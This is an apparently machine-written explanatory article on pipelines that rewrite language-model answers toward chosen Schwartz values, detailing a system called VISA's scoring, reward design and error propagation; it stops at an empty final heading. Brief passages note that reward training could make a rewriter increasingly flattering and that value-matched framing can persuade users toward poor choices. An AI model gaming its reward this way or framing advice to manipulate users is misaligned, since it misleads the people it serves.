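# Modular pipelines for steering language model outputs toward specified values

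## What it means to steer a model's answers toward chosen values

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce more of it, one piece at a time. Steering such a model toward chosen values means changing its answers so that they favour some priorities over others, such as security over adventure or loyalty over personal success. People do this by rewording the request, altering the model, or using a modular pipeline, which leaves the model alone and passes its answer through separate programs that measure the values in the answer and rewrite it.

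Steering a model toward particular values can change the advice it gives. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave a model the same dilemma under several kinds of steering. The user could take up a residency that would pay for six months of work on a series about street vendors, in cities of the user's choosing and without a boss. But the user also organises medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and gives a sister's newborn twins their late-night bottles. Given only the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity, the model advised against taking the residency for now, because "your responsibilities at home are critical to maintaining stability and well-being". When steered toward achievement and self-direction, it advised taking the residency as "a chance to demonstrate significant competence and accelerate your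 career", and suggested delegating the duties at home.

Both answers use the same facts but weigh them differently, which in this case also reversed the recommendation. A third answer could still advise the user to stay and change only the reasons, by pointing out that a series on local vendors would still be the user's own project. Steering includes both changing the emphasis and reversing the recommendation, and a method that is good at one may be bad at the other.

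Such dilemmas are a small part of what people ask. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran a classifier over 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot. It marked 92 as seeking personal advice, and 23 of those set one important value against another. (They did not look for conflicts in other kinds of request, so the true share is probably higher.)

### Schwartz's circle of values

Steering a model toward values requires a list of them, and researchers in this area mostly borrow theirs from psychology. Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A value is therefore broader than an attitude to a particular thing. Nearly everyone values both safety and novelty, but people differ in which they rank higher. Schwartz's 1992 theory has ten basic values, and a later version splits most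 of them further.

| Basic value | Goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | No split |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | No split |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | No split |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
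| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

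The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both, while values far apart tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, suits self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Seeking success for oneself is compatible with seeking power but gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) versus conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

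Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) presented the later version, with 19 values, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* and tested it on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analyses supported treating all 19 as distinct and largely supported the predicted order. They regard the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, with borders drawn partly for convenience, and they expect that merging neighbouring values will give back the original ten. So a steering system with ten values and one with 19 can share a theory. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values opposite each other in the diagram are not necessarily the pair in sharpest conflict.

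The circle is a reason for caution when steering a model. A request for more emphasis on achievement may well also lead to somewhat more emphasis on power and less on benevolence. Such an unrequested change is a side effect. But the evidence for the circle comes from how people rate their own priorities, and a model's texts may not follow the same pattern.

### Giving a text a value vector

A value vector is a list of scores, one per value, that describes what a text promotes or opposes. The usual way to get one is to give a language model the values' definitions and ask it to score the text on each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use 19 scores from 1 (the text does not reflect the value) to 6 (it strongly does). *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline of the kind described above, uses ten scores from −1 (opposes) to +1 (promotes).

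A minus sign distinguishes a text that opposes a value from one that ignores it. For example, "I never went to church" is about tradition but goes against it. Under the annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), the sentence counts as expressing the value, and annotators record its negative stance as a separate label. On a scale from 1 to 6 that measures only support, a text that attacks tradition and a text that ignores it can both get the lowest score.

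Strength is a further matter. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, call a model steerable if, when someone asks for value *a* at strength λ, its response *y* to a query *x* satisfies

I(y | x, a) ≈ λ,

where I is whatever instrument measures the strength of the value in the response. The definition is sensible, but it makes steerability relative to the instrument. With a bad I, a model can pass the test and fail the user.

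Some invented numbers show how a vector becomes an instruction. Suppose the advice to stay at home scores 0 on self-direction, 0 on achievement and +1 on benevolence, and the user wants the first two raised by 1 and the third lowered by 0.5. The value shift, written Δv, is (+1, +1, −0.5). Adding it to the original vector gives the target vector, the one that the new answer should have:

v_target = v_original + Δv = (+1, +1, +0.5).

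The arithmetic is easy, but a value vector records how a particular reader, human or machine, interprets a text, whereas a word count is the same for every reader. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of social media posts from 1,079 people. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they split over whether it expressed humility. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. Some disagreement remains even when the task is narrower. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators picked only the main value of each text from Schwartz's ten, and they agreed on 62.4% of 1,000 short Russian texts.

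### Expressing a value, holding it, acting on it

An answer that praises independence expresses the value of self-direction, but this describes the answer, not the model that gave it. Holding the value means giving it steady priority across many situations, and acting on it means making choices that favor it when values conflict. People can do one of these without the others, and models do too.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how closely they resembled each of 40 short portraits from a standard questionnaire. They then gave the models dilemmas from Reddit posts with four possible actions apiece, each matching a different value. The correlation between a model's self-reported values and the values reflected in its choices averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks. Four of the models could pick out the action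 that matched a named value 88.7% of the time, so ignorance of the values doesn't explain the low correlation. These models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also reports substantial gaps between stated values and chosen actions in six models, though choosing an action from a list is still some way from taking it.

Choices can be systematic even when the correlation is low. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four graded attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of a drug, and fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, which suggests stable priorities of a kind. Yet the attribute that the language models named as decisive matched the statistically inferred one only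 61% of the time. The parallel is loose, because these were attributes of options and not Schwartz values. By contrast, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that prompts built on Schwartz's theory can give models links between values and behaviour that resemble those in people, though it measured the behaviour by questionnaire too.

A pipeline changes only the text of an answer. The base model, which writes the original answer, keeps whatever priorities it had. If someone lets that model book flights or move money, a program that edits its sentences doesn't affect its choices.

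### Four routes to steering

Prompting changes only the input. The user or developer writes the desired values into the request, and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds) don't change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best prompt names and defines two values that are relevant to the question and matter to the user, and lists others to play down.

Activation steering changes the model's internal states while it writes. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one value and find the characteristic difference between the resulting internal states, a direction *d*. They then add *d*, scaled by a strength α, to the state *h* at each step of writing: h ← h + αd. The weights stay fixed, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface generally do not provide.

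End-to-end fine-tuning trains the answering model itself further so that it expresses the wanted values directly. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same request, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. LoRA adapters reduce the computing resources needed for either kind of training by freezing the original weights and adjusting only a small set of added ones. An engineer can remove the adapter to recover the original model, but while the adapter is in place, the answering model itself behaves differently.

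A separate pipeline changes the base model's answer after it is written and leaves the model itself unchanged. A value assessor scores the answer, an instruction translator turns a plain-language request into a value shift, and a rewriter produces the new version. These parts need their own training. The rewriter can be trained with reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The scoring rule has to account for the content as well as the values, so researchers use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Running it in both directions checks whether the rewrite has added anything to the original or lost anything from it. Researchers usually use such scores to measure consistency, the degree to which a rewrite keeps the original's meaning and facts.

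Nothing stops people from combining routes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got their closest match to users' values from a targeted prompt together with LoRA adapters.

### Why split the work, and why not

Chen and colleagues mainly want to keep the base model stable. They fine-tuned three models on material from fields such as mathematics, medicine and law, and the models' positions on four cultural scales (traditional against secular, for instance) shifted even though the training did not target them. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning has side effects on values, but because the training data concerned knowledge, it does not show that training a model on values damages its knowledge. Like a modular pipeline, prompting and activation steering leave the model's weights unchanged, so a pipeline's stability is an advantage only over fine-tuning.

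A more distinctive advantage of a pipeline is that a person can inspect its intermediate outputs: the scores of the original answer, the value shift, and the target. Steering with a prompt produces no such record. If the rewritten residency advice is too cold toward the neighbours, an engineer can check whether the assessor scored the original incorrectly, the translator set too large a drop in benevolence, or the rewriter went past the target. Chen and colleagues also say that each component can be used without the others, and Kim and colleagues say the same of their own three-part system.

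A target vector is an input, so serving a new user requires new numbers but no new training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter per value and had to add adapters together to serve a mixture. They concede that conflicting values might partly cancel out. However, a prompt can change from user to user just as easily as a vector.

However, a pipeline takes more computation than a prompt because it runs several models instead of one, and careful measurement adds to this. At the settings Kim and colleagues used, their assessor ranks an answer against five reference texts three times for each value, so ten values require thirty extra model calls per answer. Errors also carry over from each part to the next. If the assessor misjudges the original answer and so sets the wrong target, the rewriter will produce the wrong answer even if it hits that target exactly.

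Splitting the work also assumes that values can be separated from content, and the residency dilemma casts doubt on that. "Stay" and "go" contradict each other, so a rewriter that turned one into the other should score badly on entailment, however well it matched the target vector. A rewriter with a strong incentive to preserve meaning will therefore learn to leave the recommendation alone. It can emphasize whatever independence staying at home offers, but a user who puts achievement first may reasonably want to hear that they should go. Prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning all take effect before the recommendation is written, and in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's example each of them reversed it when aimed at the user's values.

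## How a three-part pipeline turns an instruction into a rewritten answer

VISA, the pipeline that Chen and colleagues built, is the clearest example of dividing the work among an assessor, a translator and a rewriter. (The name stands for Value Injection via Shielded Adaptation.) It starts from a finished answer, and it doesn't matter which model wrote that answer. The pipeline needs a question *x*, an answer *y*_orig and a plain-language instruction *I*, such as "Make this response more conservation-oriented". It then takes four steps:

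1. The instruction translator T reads all three texts and predicts the value shift: Δv = T(x, y_orig, I).
2. The value assessor D reads the question and the answer and scores the answer on Schwartz's ten values: v_orig = D(x, y_orig).
3. Arithmetic gives the target: v_target = clip(v_orig + Δv, −1, 1).
4. The rewriter π writes the new answer from the question, the original answer and the target: y_new ~ π(· | x, y_orig, v_target).

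The clip function replaces any score above 1 with 1 and any score below −1 with −1, so part of a large request can get lost. The symbol ~ means the rewriter samples its text, as language models usually do, so the same inputs can give different rewrites.

The translator divides a request for more "conservation" into separate changes to security, conformity and tradition. It reads the original answer to set the size of each change, because the right amount depends on what is already there. It doesn't receive the assessor's scores, so the two steps can run at the same time. This is faster, but the translator and the assessor may rate the values in the original answer differently.

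The rewriter receives the user's instruction only as ten numbers. If a user asks for an answer that is "more conservation-oriented, but still funny", the numbers can represent "more conservation-oriented" but not "still funny".

### Training the assessor and the translator

The assessor and the translator both output ten numbers, and Chen and colleagues train both by minimising squared error. For the assessor, the quantity to minimise is the average over the training examples of

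‖D(x, y) − v‖²,

where v is the vector that the example gives as correct and ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared differences over the ten values. The translator's version is the same, with the predicted shift T(x, y_orig, I) in place of the score and the correct Δv in place of v. Squaring makes large errors expensive: being wrong by 1 on a single value costs as much as being wrong by 0.5 on four.

Training the assessor on squared error also makes middling scores ambiguous, because it pushes predictions toward the average label. Suppose that among very similar answers, half are labeled 0 for security and half are labeled +1. Always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while always predicting 0, or always 1, gives 0.5. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean that an answer mildly supports security, or that the labels for such answers are split between strong support and none, and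 the vector doesn't show which.

Chen and colleagues describe the assessor as a distilled copy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It learns to reproduce the larger model's reading of values at a much lower cost. It scores an answer together with its question, which is better than scoring isolated sentences because the values an answer expresses can depend on the question. For example, a reader can't tell what values "Yes, go ahead" expresses without knowing whether the question was about skydiving or visiting a grandmother.

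The translator is the least documented of the three parts. Each of its training examples needs an instruction and a correct shift, but Chen and colleagues' dataset consists of answers and vectors, and they don't explain who or what wrote the instructions. If a language model wrote the instructions from the vectors, they are probably tidier than what users type.

### The VCR-45K data

VCR-45K (Value-Conditioned Rewriting) contains 45,442 examples, each with a source answer, a target vector and a rewritten answer. Chen and colleagues took the rewritten answers from Community Alignment, an existing dataset of people's choices between answers, so none of them was actually written as a rewrite.

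That dataset suited them because of how it was made. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 21 language models with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the people's preferences, because nearly all the models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. Taking four ordinary samples from one model didn't help much, since a traditional answer turned up about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values". They then collected 233,319 comparisons between such answers from 3,603 people, who explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

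Chen and colleagues gave a language model the question, the chosen answer, a rejected answer and the written explanation. The model scored both answers on all ten values using a five-point scale (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). The coarse scale makes the model decide whether an answer promotes or opposes a value, and comparing two answers makes differences easier to see than scoring one alone. The model also had to treat the explanation as true, so if a person wrote that they liked an answer because it was safe, that answer had to score high on security.

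The explanations tie the scores to what a person thought, but people were explaining why they preferred an answer, not which values it expressed. Zhang and colleagues quote one annotator who liked an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. That preference could reflect benevolence, tolerance, or just a liking for sensible prose. Treating the explanation as the truth about the answer's values turns one reader's taste into a fixed property of the text.

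Chen and colleagues then filtered the samples. The same chosen answer often appears in several comparisons, each with a different rejected answer, so it receives several vectors. They took high variance among these vectors as a sign that the answer's values were ambiguous, and removed the 15% of samples with the highest variance. They also removed pairs whose two vectors were almost the same. This filtering is reasonable, but the variance comes from one model's scores across comparisons, so an answer the model scores consistently would pass even if people disagreed about its values. The filtering also means that the assessor is trained on clearer texts than those it will assess in use.

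Chen and colleagues report 7,452 different vectors in the data, out of nearly ten million possible with ten values on a five-point scale. Most scores are positive. Self-direction averages 0.51 and achievement 0.39, as one would expect from chatbots that tend to encourage people. Negative scores, which indicate opposition to a value, are rare. Even for conformity, where they are relatively common, they make up only about 7% of the scores. The data therefore has many examples of supporting a value slightly more or less, but few of arguing against one.

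They also report that the two answers in a pair have the same score on a given value more than half the time on average, and 83% of the time for power. They take this as evidence that the data will teach the rewriter to change one value without disturbing others. I am less sure that this follows for power, because most everyday answers have nothing to do with power, so both answers in a pair would score 0 on it whatever else differed.

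A more basic difficulty is that the two answers in a pair were never versions of each other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who is struggling with a loss. One answer is a hope that the love and support of the user's faith will bring strength, and another is a reminder that healing takes time. These differ in content as well as values. A rewriter trained on such pairs learns to write an answer with the right values, but not to preserve the content of the original.

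### Training the rewriter

Chen and colleagues nevertheless begin with those pairs. In the main experiments, their rewriter is Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model with about four billion weights. They first train all of those weights on the pairs with supervised fine-tuning. The difficulty with the pairs shows up in their results, where supervised training alone left consistency below 0.3 in all four models they tried, lower than before training.

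The second stage is meant to repair this. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model's attempts at the same task compete with each other. The translator and assessor are now frozen and supply a target for each input. The rewriter writes eight candidates, the assessor scores each one, and an entailment model compares each with the original answer. The reward for a candidate is

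R = cos(v_pred, v_target) + 1 + consistency,

where v_pred is the assessor's vector for the candidate. Cosine similarity is the product a · b of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, and it ignores how long they are. Adding 1 puts the value part between 0 and 2. Consistency lies between 0 and 1, so the most a candidate can earn is 3.

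Some invented numbers show how the two parts trade off. Someone asks what to do on a first holiday alone, and the answer recommends a guided walk along a famous trail. The assessor gives it 0.5 for security, 0 for stimulation and 0.5 for achievement. The user wants something less cautious and more exciting, which the translator turns into (−0.5, +1, 0). The target is then (0, 1, 0.5). Suppose the rewriter produces these three candidates:

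| Candidate | Measured vector | Cosine + 1 | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the original | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.32 | 1.0 | 2.32 |
| Describes the same walk as more of an adventure | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.95 | 0.9 | 2.85 |
| Adds a night climb that the original never mentioned | (0, 1, 0.5) | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.60 |

For the second candidate, the dot product of the two vectors is 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and their lengths are about 0.71 and 1.12, which gives a cosine of 0.95. This candidate has only half the stimulation the user asked for, but it still ranks above the one that matches the target perfectly, because the night climb lowers consistency more than it improves the match on values.

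GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. The advantage of candidate *j* is

A_j = (R_j − R̄) / (σ + ε),

where R̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With just these three candidates, R̄ is 2.59 and σ is 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.25 for the copy, +1.20 for the adventurous version and +0.05 for the night climb. Training makes texts like the adventurous version more likely and copies less likely, and it hardly touches the night climb. In a group of worse attempts the night climb would have had a large positive advantage. What counts is being better than the other attempts at the same input, so a hard input doesn't drag down everything the rewriter tries on it.

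An older method, proximal policy optimization, compares each reward with a prediction from a second model. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need to train that model. The average includes the candidate's own reward, which biases the estimate, but before the division by σ this only shrinks each step by one eighth, without changing its direction.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that training improves steadily. A known result puts a lower bound on the reward a model will earn after an update, provided the update isn't too large. Their training rule discourages large updates but doesn't prevent them, so the guarantee is only approximate. It also applies only to the reward that the assessor and the entailment model compute, so if the assessor scores flattery as benevolence, training can steadily make the rewriter more flattering.

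To compute the consistency score, Chen and colleagues run the entailment model in both directions, and the averages they report fit a formula that counts the "forward" score twice. For GPT-4o with a simple prompt, for example, (2 × 0.8171 + 0.7151) / 3 gives their figure of 0.7831. One kind of mistake therefore apparently counts double, but it is unclear which, because the paper defines "forward" in two ways. In the main text, it means that the original implies the rewrite, which would catch invented material. In the appendix, it means that the rewrite implies the original, which would catch omissions.

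Chen and colleagues also don't name the entailment model. Their prompt for it closely matches the one for Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, which is openly available, so they probably used that. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the open version supports only English, and its underlying model was trained mostly on short texts. The language limit could matter because two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept only the English ones.

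### What the rewriter may change

The rewriter also works under a long written prompt, which gives it the role of a "Fact-Preserving Value Stylist". The prompt defines what each target score requires:

| Target score | What the rewriter should do |
|---|---|
| +1 | Make the value the reason why the facts matter |
| +0.5 | Support the value through the choice of adjectives |
| 0 | Give the value no special emphasis |
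| −0.5 | Mention relevant facts without praising this aspect of them |
| −1 | Shift attention to something else, or present the fact as a necessary trade-off |

The rewriter may change adjectives and adverbs, reorder points and give new reasons for the same action. One example in the prompt changes "risky" to "bold" for a target high in stimulation. The rewriter may not invent features, numbers or events, or drop important information, so if the original has three steps, the rewrite must keep all three.

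In the assessor's training labels, −1 means that a text opposes a value, but in the prompt it means playing the value down. If the target for tradition is −1, a rewriter that follows the prompt will mostly avoid the subject, and a good assessor should then score the result near 0. The reward, however, is higher for a text that argues against tradition. Because the data contains so few negative scores, this conflict may seldom arise, but VISA has also had the least training for requests to criticise something.

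The most important rule for VISA's rewriter is that it must not change the core advice. If the original answer recommends buying Stock A, the rewrite may not recommend Bond B instead, but it may call Stock A a "smart ambition" for someone who values achievement or a "calculated move" for someone who values security.

Chen and colleagues' case study fits this rule well. A user wants help with prioritising tasks, and the target emphasises self-direction, achievement, security, conformity and benevolence. VISA keeps the advice and changes the framing, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 and a consistency of 0.87. But this is an easy case, because a good way to order one's tasks can serve all five values at once.

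### Should values change the advice?

One objection is that people with different values often want different advice, not the same advice in different words. A cautious investor who asks where to put their savings wants to hear about bonds, and describing a stock as a calculated move doesn't reduce its risk.

Removing the rule from the prompt wouldn't be enough to meet this objection, because the reward for consistency also discourages a change of advice. In the invented scores for the residency dilemma, the advice to stay at home has the vector (0, 0, 1) for self-direction, achievement and benevolence, and the target is (1, 1, 0.5). An exact copy of the original has a cosine of 0.33 and earns about 2.33. A rewrite that recommends leaving and matches the target perfectly gets 2 for its values, but its consistency may be close to 0, for a total of about 2. The rewriter would then earn more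 by copying the original than by giving this user the advice that suits them. A version that still recommends staying, but stresses the freedom and success a local series could bring, might score (0.5, 0.5, 1) with a consistency of 0.8, and would earn 2.62.

This applies beyond the example. A perfect value match with consistency *c* gets 2 + *c*, and a copy gets 2 plus the cosine between the original vector and the target. Reversing the advice therefore gets a higher total than copying only if *c* is larger than that cosine. Since most scores in the data are positive, the two vectors will usually point in broadly similar directions and have a cosine well above 0.

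Other researchers locate values in the recommendation itself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell their assessor to rate only the concrete recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning, and to give no credit for naming a value. An answer presented as supporting benevolence scores on it only if it recommends caring for someone. Under these instructions, giving new reasons for the same advice could still raise a score, but changing "risky" to "bold" probably shouldn't.

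Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) use a stricter assessor in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. It counts a value as present only if removing it would change the final recommendation, and it uses only that recommendation to decide whether the text supports or opposes the value. The assessor is part of VIVALDI, a pipeline that also edits finished answers. One component extracts the values in the answer, another compares them with a target, a planner writes repair instructions and a rewriter carries them out. A verifier then keeps the new version if it matches the target at least as well as the best one so far. The target comes from the model's own statement of which values it would encourage in that situation, rather than from a user's request. After up to two rounds of rewriting, agreement with the target rose from 0.451 to 0.577 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

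The disagreement is partly about what it means for an answer to express a value. Chen and colleagues treat tone, framing and emphasis as enough, so they could count a rewrite as successful if it recommends Stock A for more cautious-sounding reasons. By Rakshit and colleagues' definition, that rewrite may not have changed the answer's values at all.

Framing can also do harm. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that answers matched to a person's values are likely to be more persuasive to them. They are concerned about people using value profiles to manipulate others, but VISA's rule raises a similar worry even when nobody intends harm. The base model produces a recommendation without regard to the user's values, and the rewriter then presents it in the terms that user finds most convincing. Our cautious investor may therefore buy a stock that a cautious adviser would have recommended against.

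The rule that the rewriter must keep the recommendation protects facts. Many recommendations depend on knowledge, such as which drug to take, which form to file, or whether a beam will hold. A rewriter that may change the recommendation to suit someone who values adventure could change these as well. The consistency score can't distinguish a legitimate change of advice from an invented dose, because it drops for both. The rewriter may also be a worse source of new advice, since it is small and has learned mostly to rephrase, while the base model may be large and well informed. By contrast, VIVALDI's verifier accepts or rejects rewrites by their values alone, so a rewrite that matches the target values but gets a fact wrong can pass.

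I think the reply is right for most questions but wrong for dilemmas. If the facts are enough to determine what someone should do, a change of values shouldn't change the answer. But when the facts leave two reasonable options, as in the residency case, the answer should depend on the user's priorities, and a pipeline that can't take them into account leaves out the most important consideration. Such dilemmas made up a tiny share of the requests Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled, but they are where people have the most reason to want steering.

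A pipeline could handle dilemmas differently from other questions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system already includes a classifier that marks which values a question raises, and the system leaves the answer unsteered if there are none. A similar classifier could send dilemmas back to the base model, with the user's values in the prompt, and send everything else to the rewriter. This would make the parts less separate, but the better-informed model would revise the advice.

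Whichever rule a pipeline adopts, someone should check that the rewriter follows it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) ran such a check on a related task. A model rewrote comments from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, making the tone more receptive while keeping the commenter's judgement. A second model then checked whether each rewrite still blamed the same party about as strongly, ignoring differences in tone and hedging. Chen and colleagues report no such check. Their consistency score covers the whole text at once, so a long rewrite that reverses one sentence could still score well, even if that sentence was the recommendation.

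## How errors pass from one part to the next

Mistakes by the assessor and the translator affect the rewriter's output even when the rewriter follows all its rules. Chen and colleagues don't analyse how these mistakes carry through, but the equations they published for VISA are enough to work it out. The derivation below isn't theirs, and its error sizes are invented.

### Which errors cancel

Take a single value, such as security. Let *v* be the original answer's true score, meaning the score that a careful panel of readers would settle on. The assessor reports

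v + b + e₁,

where *b* is a constant bias and *e*₁ is noise, which varies from text to text and averages zero. The user wants a shift of Δ, and the translator outputs Δ + *t*, where *t* is its error. The target is then v + b + e₁ + Δ + t.

Assume for now that the target stays between −1 and 1, so clipping has no effect, and that the rewriter hits it exactly, as measured by the assessor. The assessor's score for the new answer is the true score plus the same bias and some fresh noise *e*₂, so

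v_new + b + e₂ = v + b + e₁ + Δ + t,

v_new = v + Δ + t + e₁ − e₂.

The assessor's bias cancels out if it is the same for every text. An assessor that always overrates security by the same amount sets the target too high, but it overrates the new answer by just as much. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still measures weight loss correctly for the same reason. The translator's error passes through in full, and the assessor's noise enters twice, once from each text.

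If these errors are independent, their variances add. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for the translator and 0.2 for the assessor, the error per value is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.41, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, a request for +0.5 would move the value in the wrong direction about one time in nine. Halving the translator's error would reduce the total to 0.32, and halving the assessor's smaller error would reduce it nearly as much, to 0.33.

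Treating *e*₁ and *e*₂ as independent probably overstates the error. A rewrite shares much of its wording with the original, so the assessor may well make similar mistakes on both, and similar mistakes partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between *e*₁ and *e*₂, the error falls from 0.41 to 0.36. However, rewriters also miss their targets, which adds error. Chen and colleagues report an average distance of 0.78 between measured and target vectors, or roughly 0.25 per value. Including that as another independent error raises the original 0.41 to 0.48.

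The derivation also affects how to test an assessor on its own. Suppose one assessor has a bias of 0.3 and noise of 0.1, and another has no bias and noise of 0.25. Measured against human scores, the first has a larger typical error, 0.32 compared with 0.25. But it performs much better in the pipeline, because its bias cancels and its noise is small. Choosing an assessor by average error alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

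### Where the cancellation fails

The assessor's bias cancels only when the user asks for a change, because the assessor then scores both the original answer and the new one. If an engineer skips the translator and enters a target directly, for instance from a user's questionnaire, the assessor scores only the new answer, and its bias remains. An assessor that overrates security by 0.4 will then accept an answer that is 0.4 below the target on security.

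Clipping causes a similar loss even for a requested change. Suppose the original's true security score is 0.5, but the assessor overrates it by 0.4 and reports 0.9. The user asks for an increase of 0.5, and the clip function cuts the sum from 1.4 to 1. The rewriter then produces an answer that the assessor scores at 1. If the assessor is still overrating by 0.4, the answer's true score is 0.6, so it has risen by only 0.1 even though the measured score matches the target. Since most scores in VISA's training data are positive, requests for more of a value are more likely to reach this limit than requests for less.

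The bias may also depend on style. For example, an assessor might overrate the stimulation in plain prose by 0.1 and in prose full of words like "daring" by 0.4. If the rewriter turns the first kind of prose into the second, the new answer falls 0.3 short of the request. VISA prompts the rewriter to work partly through adjectives, so the original and the rewrite will often differ in this way.

VISA's reward adds a further problem, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. If the target is (1, 0.5) and the rewrite measures (0.2, 0.1), the cosine is 1, although the two vectors are 0.89 apart. Magnitude distinguishes a request for a little more security from a request for a lot, yet Chen and colleagues defend the cosine as "robust to magnitude variations". A rewrite that changes the values too little may even earn a higher total reward than one that matches the target,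 since a light edit usually preserves more of the original's meaning. A target of all zeros, for an answer that favours no value, has no direction, so every candidate gets the same reward for its values.

The cosine also reintroduces the assessor's bias. Suppose the true score should be 0.5 on every value, but the assessor overrates each by 0.4, so each measured target is 0.9. A rewrite at half strength measures 0.45 on each value and gets a cosine of 1, the maximum. Its true scores are only 0.05, although half strength should give 0.25.

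The supervised stage and the written prompt give VISA's rewriter some guidance about strength, but its reinforcement learning adds none. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite texts, using the squared distance from the target as the penalty. An output that changes in the right direction but falls short of the target therefore gets a lower reward than one that reaches it.

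### Information lost between the parts

Besides receiving wrong numbers, a part can fail because it does not receive information it needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in pipelines that solve mathematics problems in several steps, with a separate language model call for each. In one condition, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. The largest difference was for gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0% of the problems in the first condition and 55.5% in the second. A single call to the same model, without the pipeline, solved 79.5%.

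The loss depended heavily on what one stage passed to the next. When the first stage of a three-stage pipeline listed only the quantities and the question, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points. When it also had to list "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. Extra text alone didn't restore accuracy on another set of problems, where Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the repeated problem with blanks.

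A value vector is an extreme case of a condensed list. VISA avoids the worst of the problem because its rewriter is also given the question and the original answer, but the rewriter is never given the user's instruction. Bu and colleagues found that, in pipelines that lost information at one handover, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models. In VISA, that later stage is the rewriter, so giving it the instruction might preserve a request such as "but still funny", although it could then follow the instruction where the wording conflicts with the value vector. The loss in VISA is probably smaller than in these experiments, because a rewrite can be partly right, while one missing relationship can ruin a calculation.

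Early mistakes also become harder to spot as later stages build on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline that starts with a cost of $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion, then uses the wrong figure to calculate a growth rate. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of such errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. Similarly, a target vector doesn't show where its scores came from. A security score of 0.9 could come from a cautious original, a large request, or an assessor's mistake.

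Splitting up a task doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than a competent single model, while structured handovers improved accuracy. It also found that a part's reliability can depend on the task. As the planner, GPT-4o introduced errors in 11.02% of code-generation cases but 40.49% of cases on the hardest benchmark. A translator that does well on tidy instructions may likewise do badly on the ones people actually type.

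### When the assessor also sets the reward

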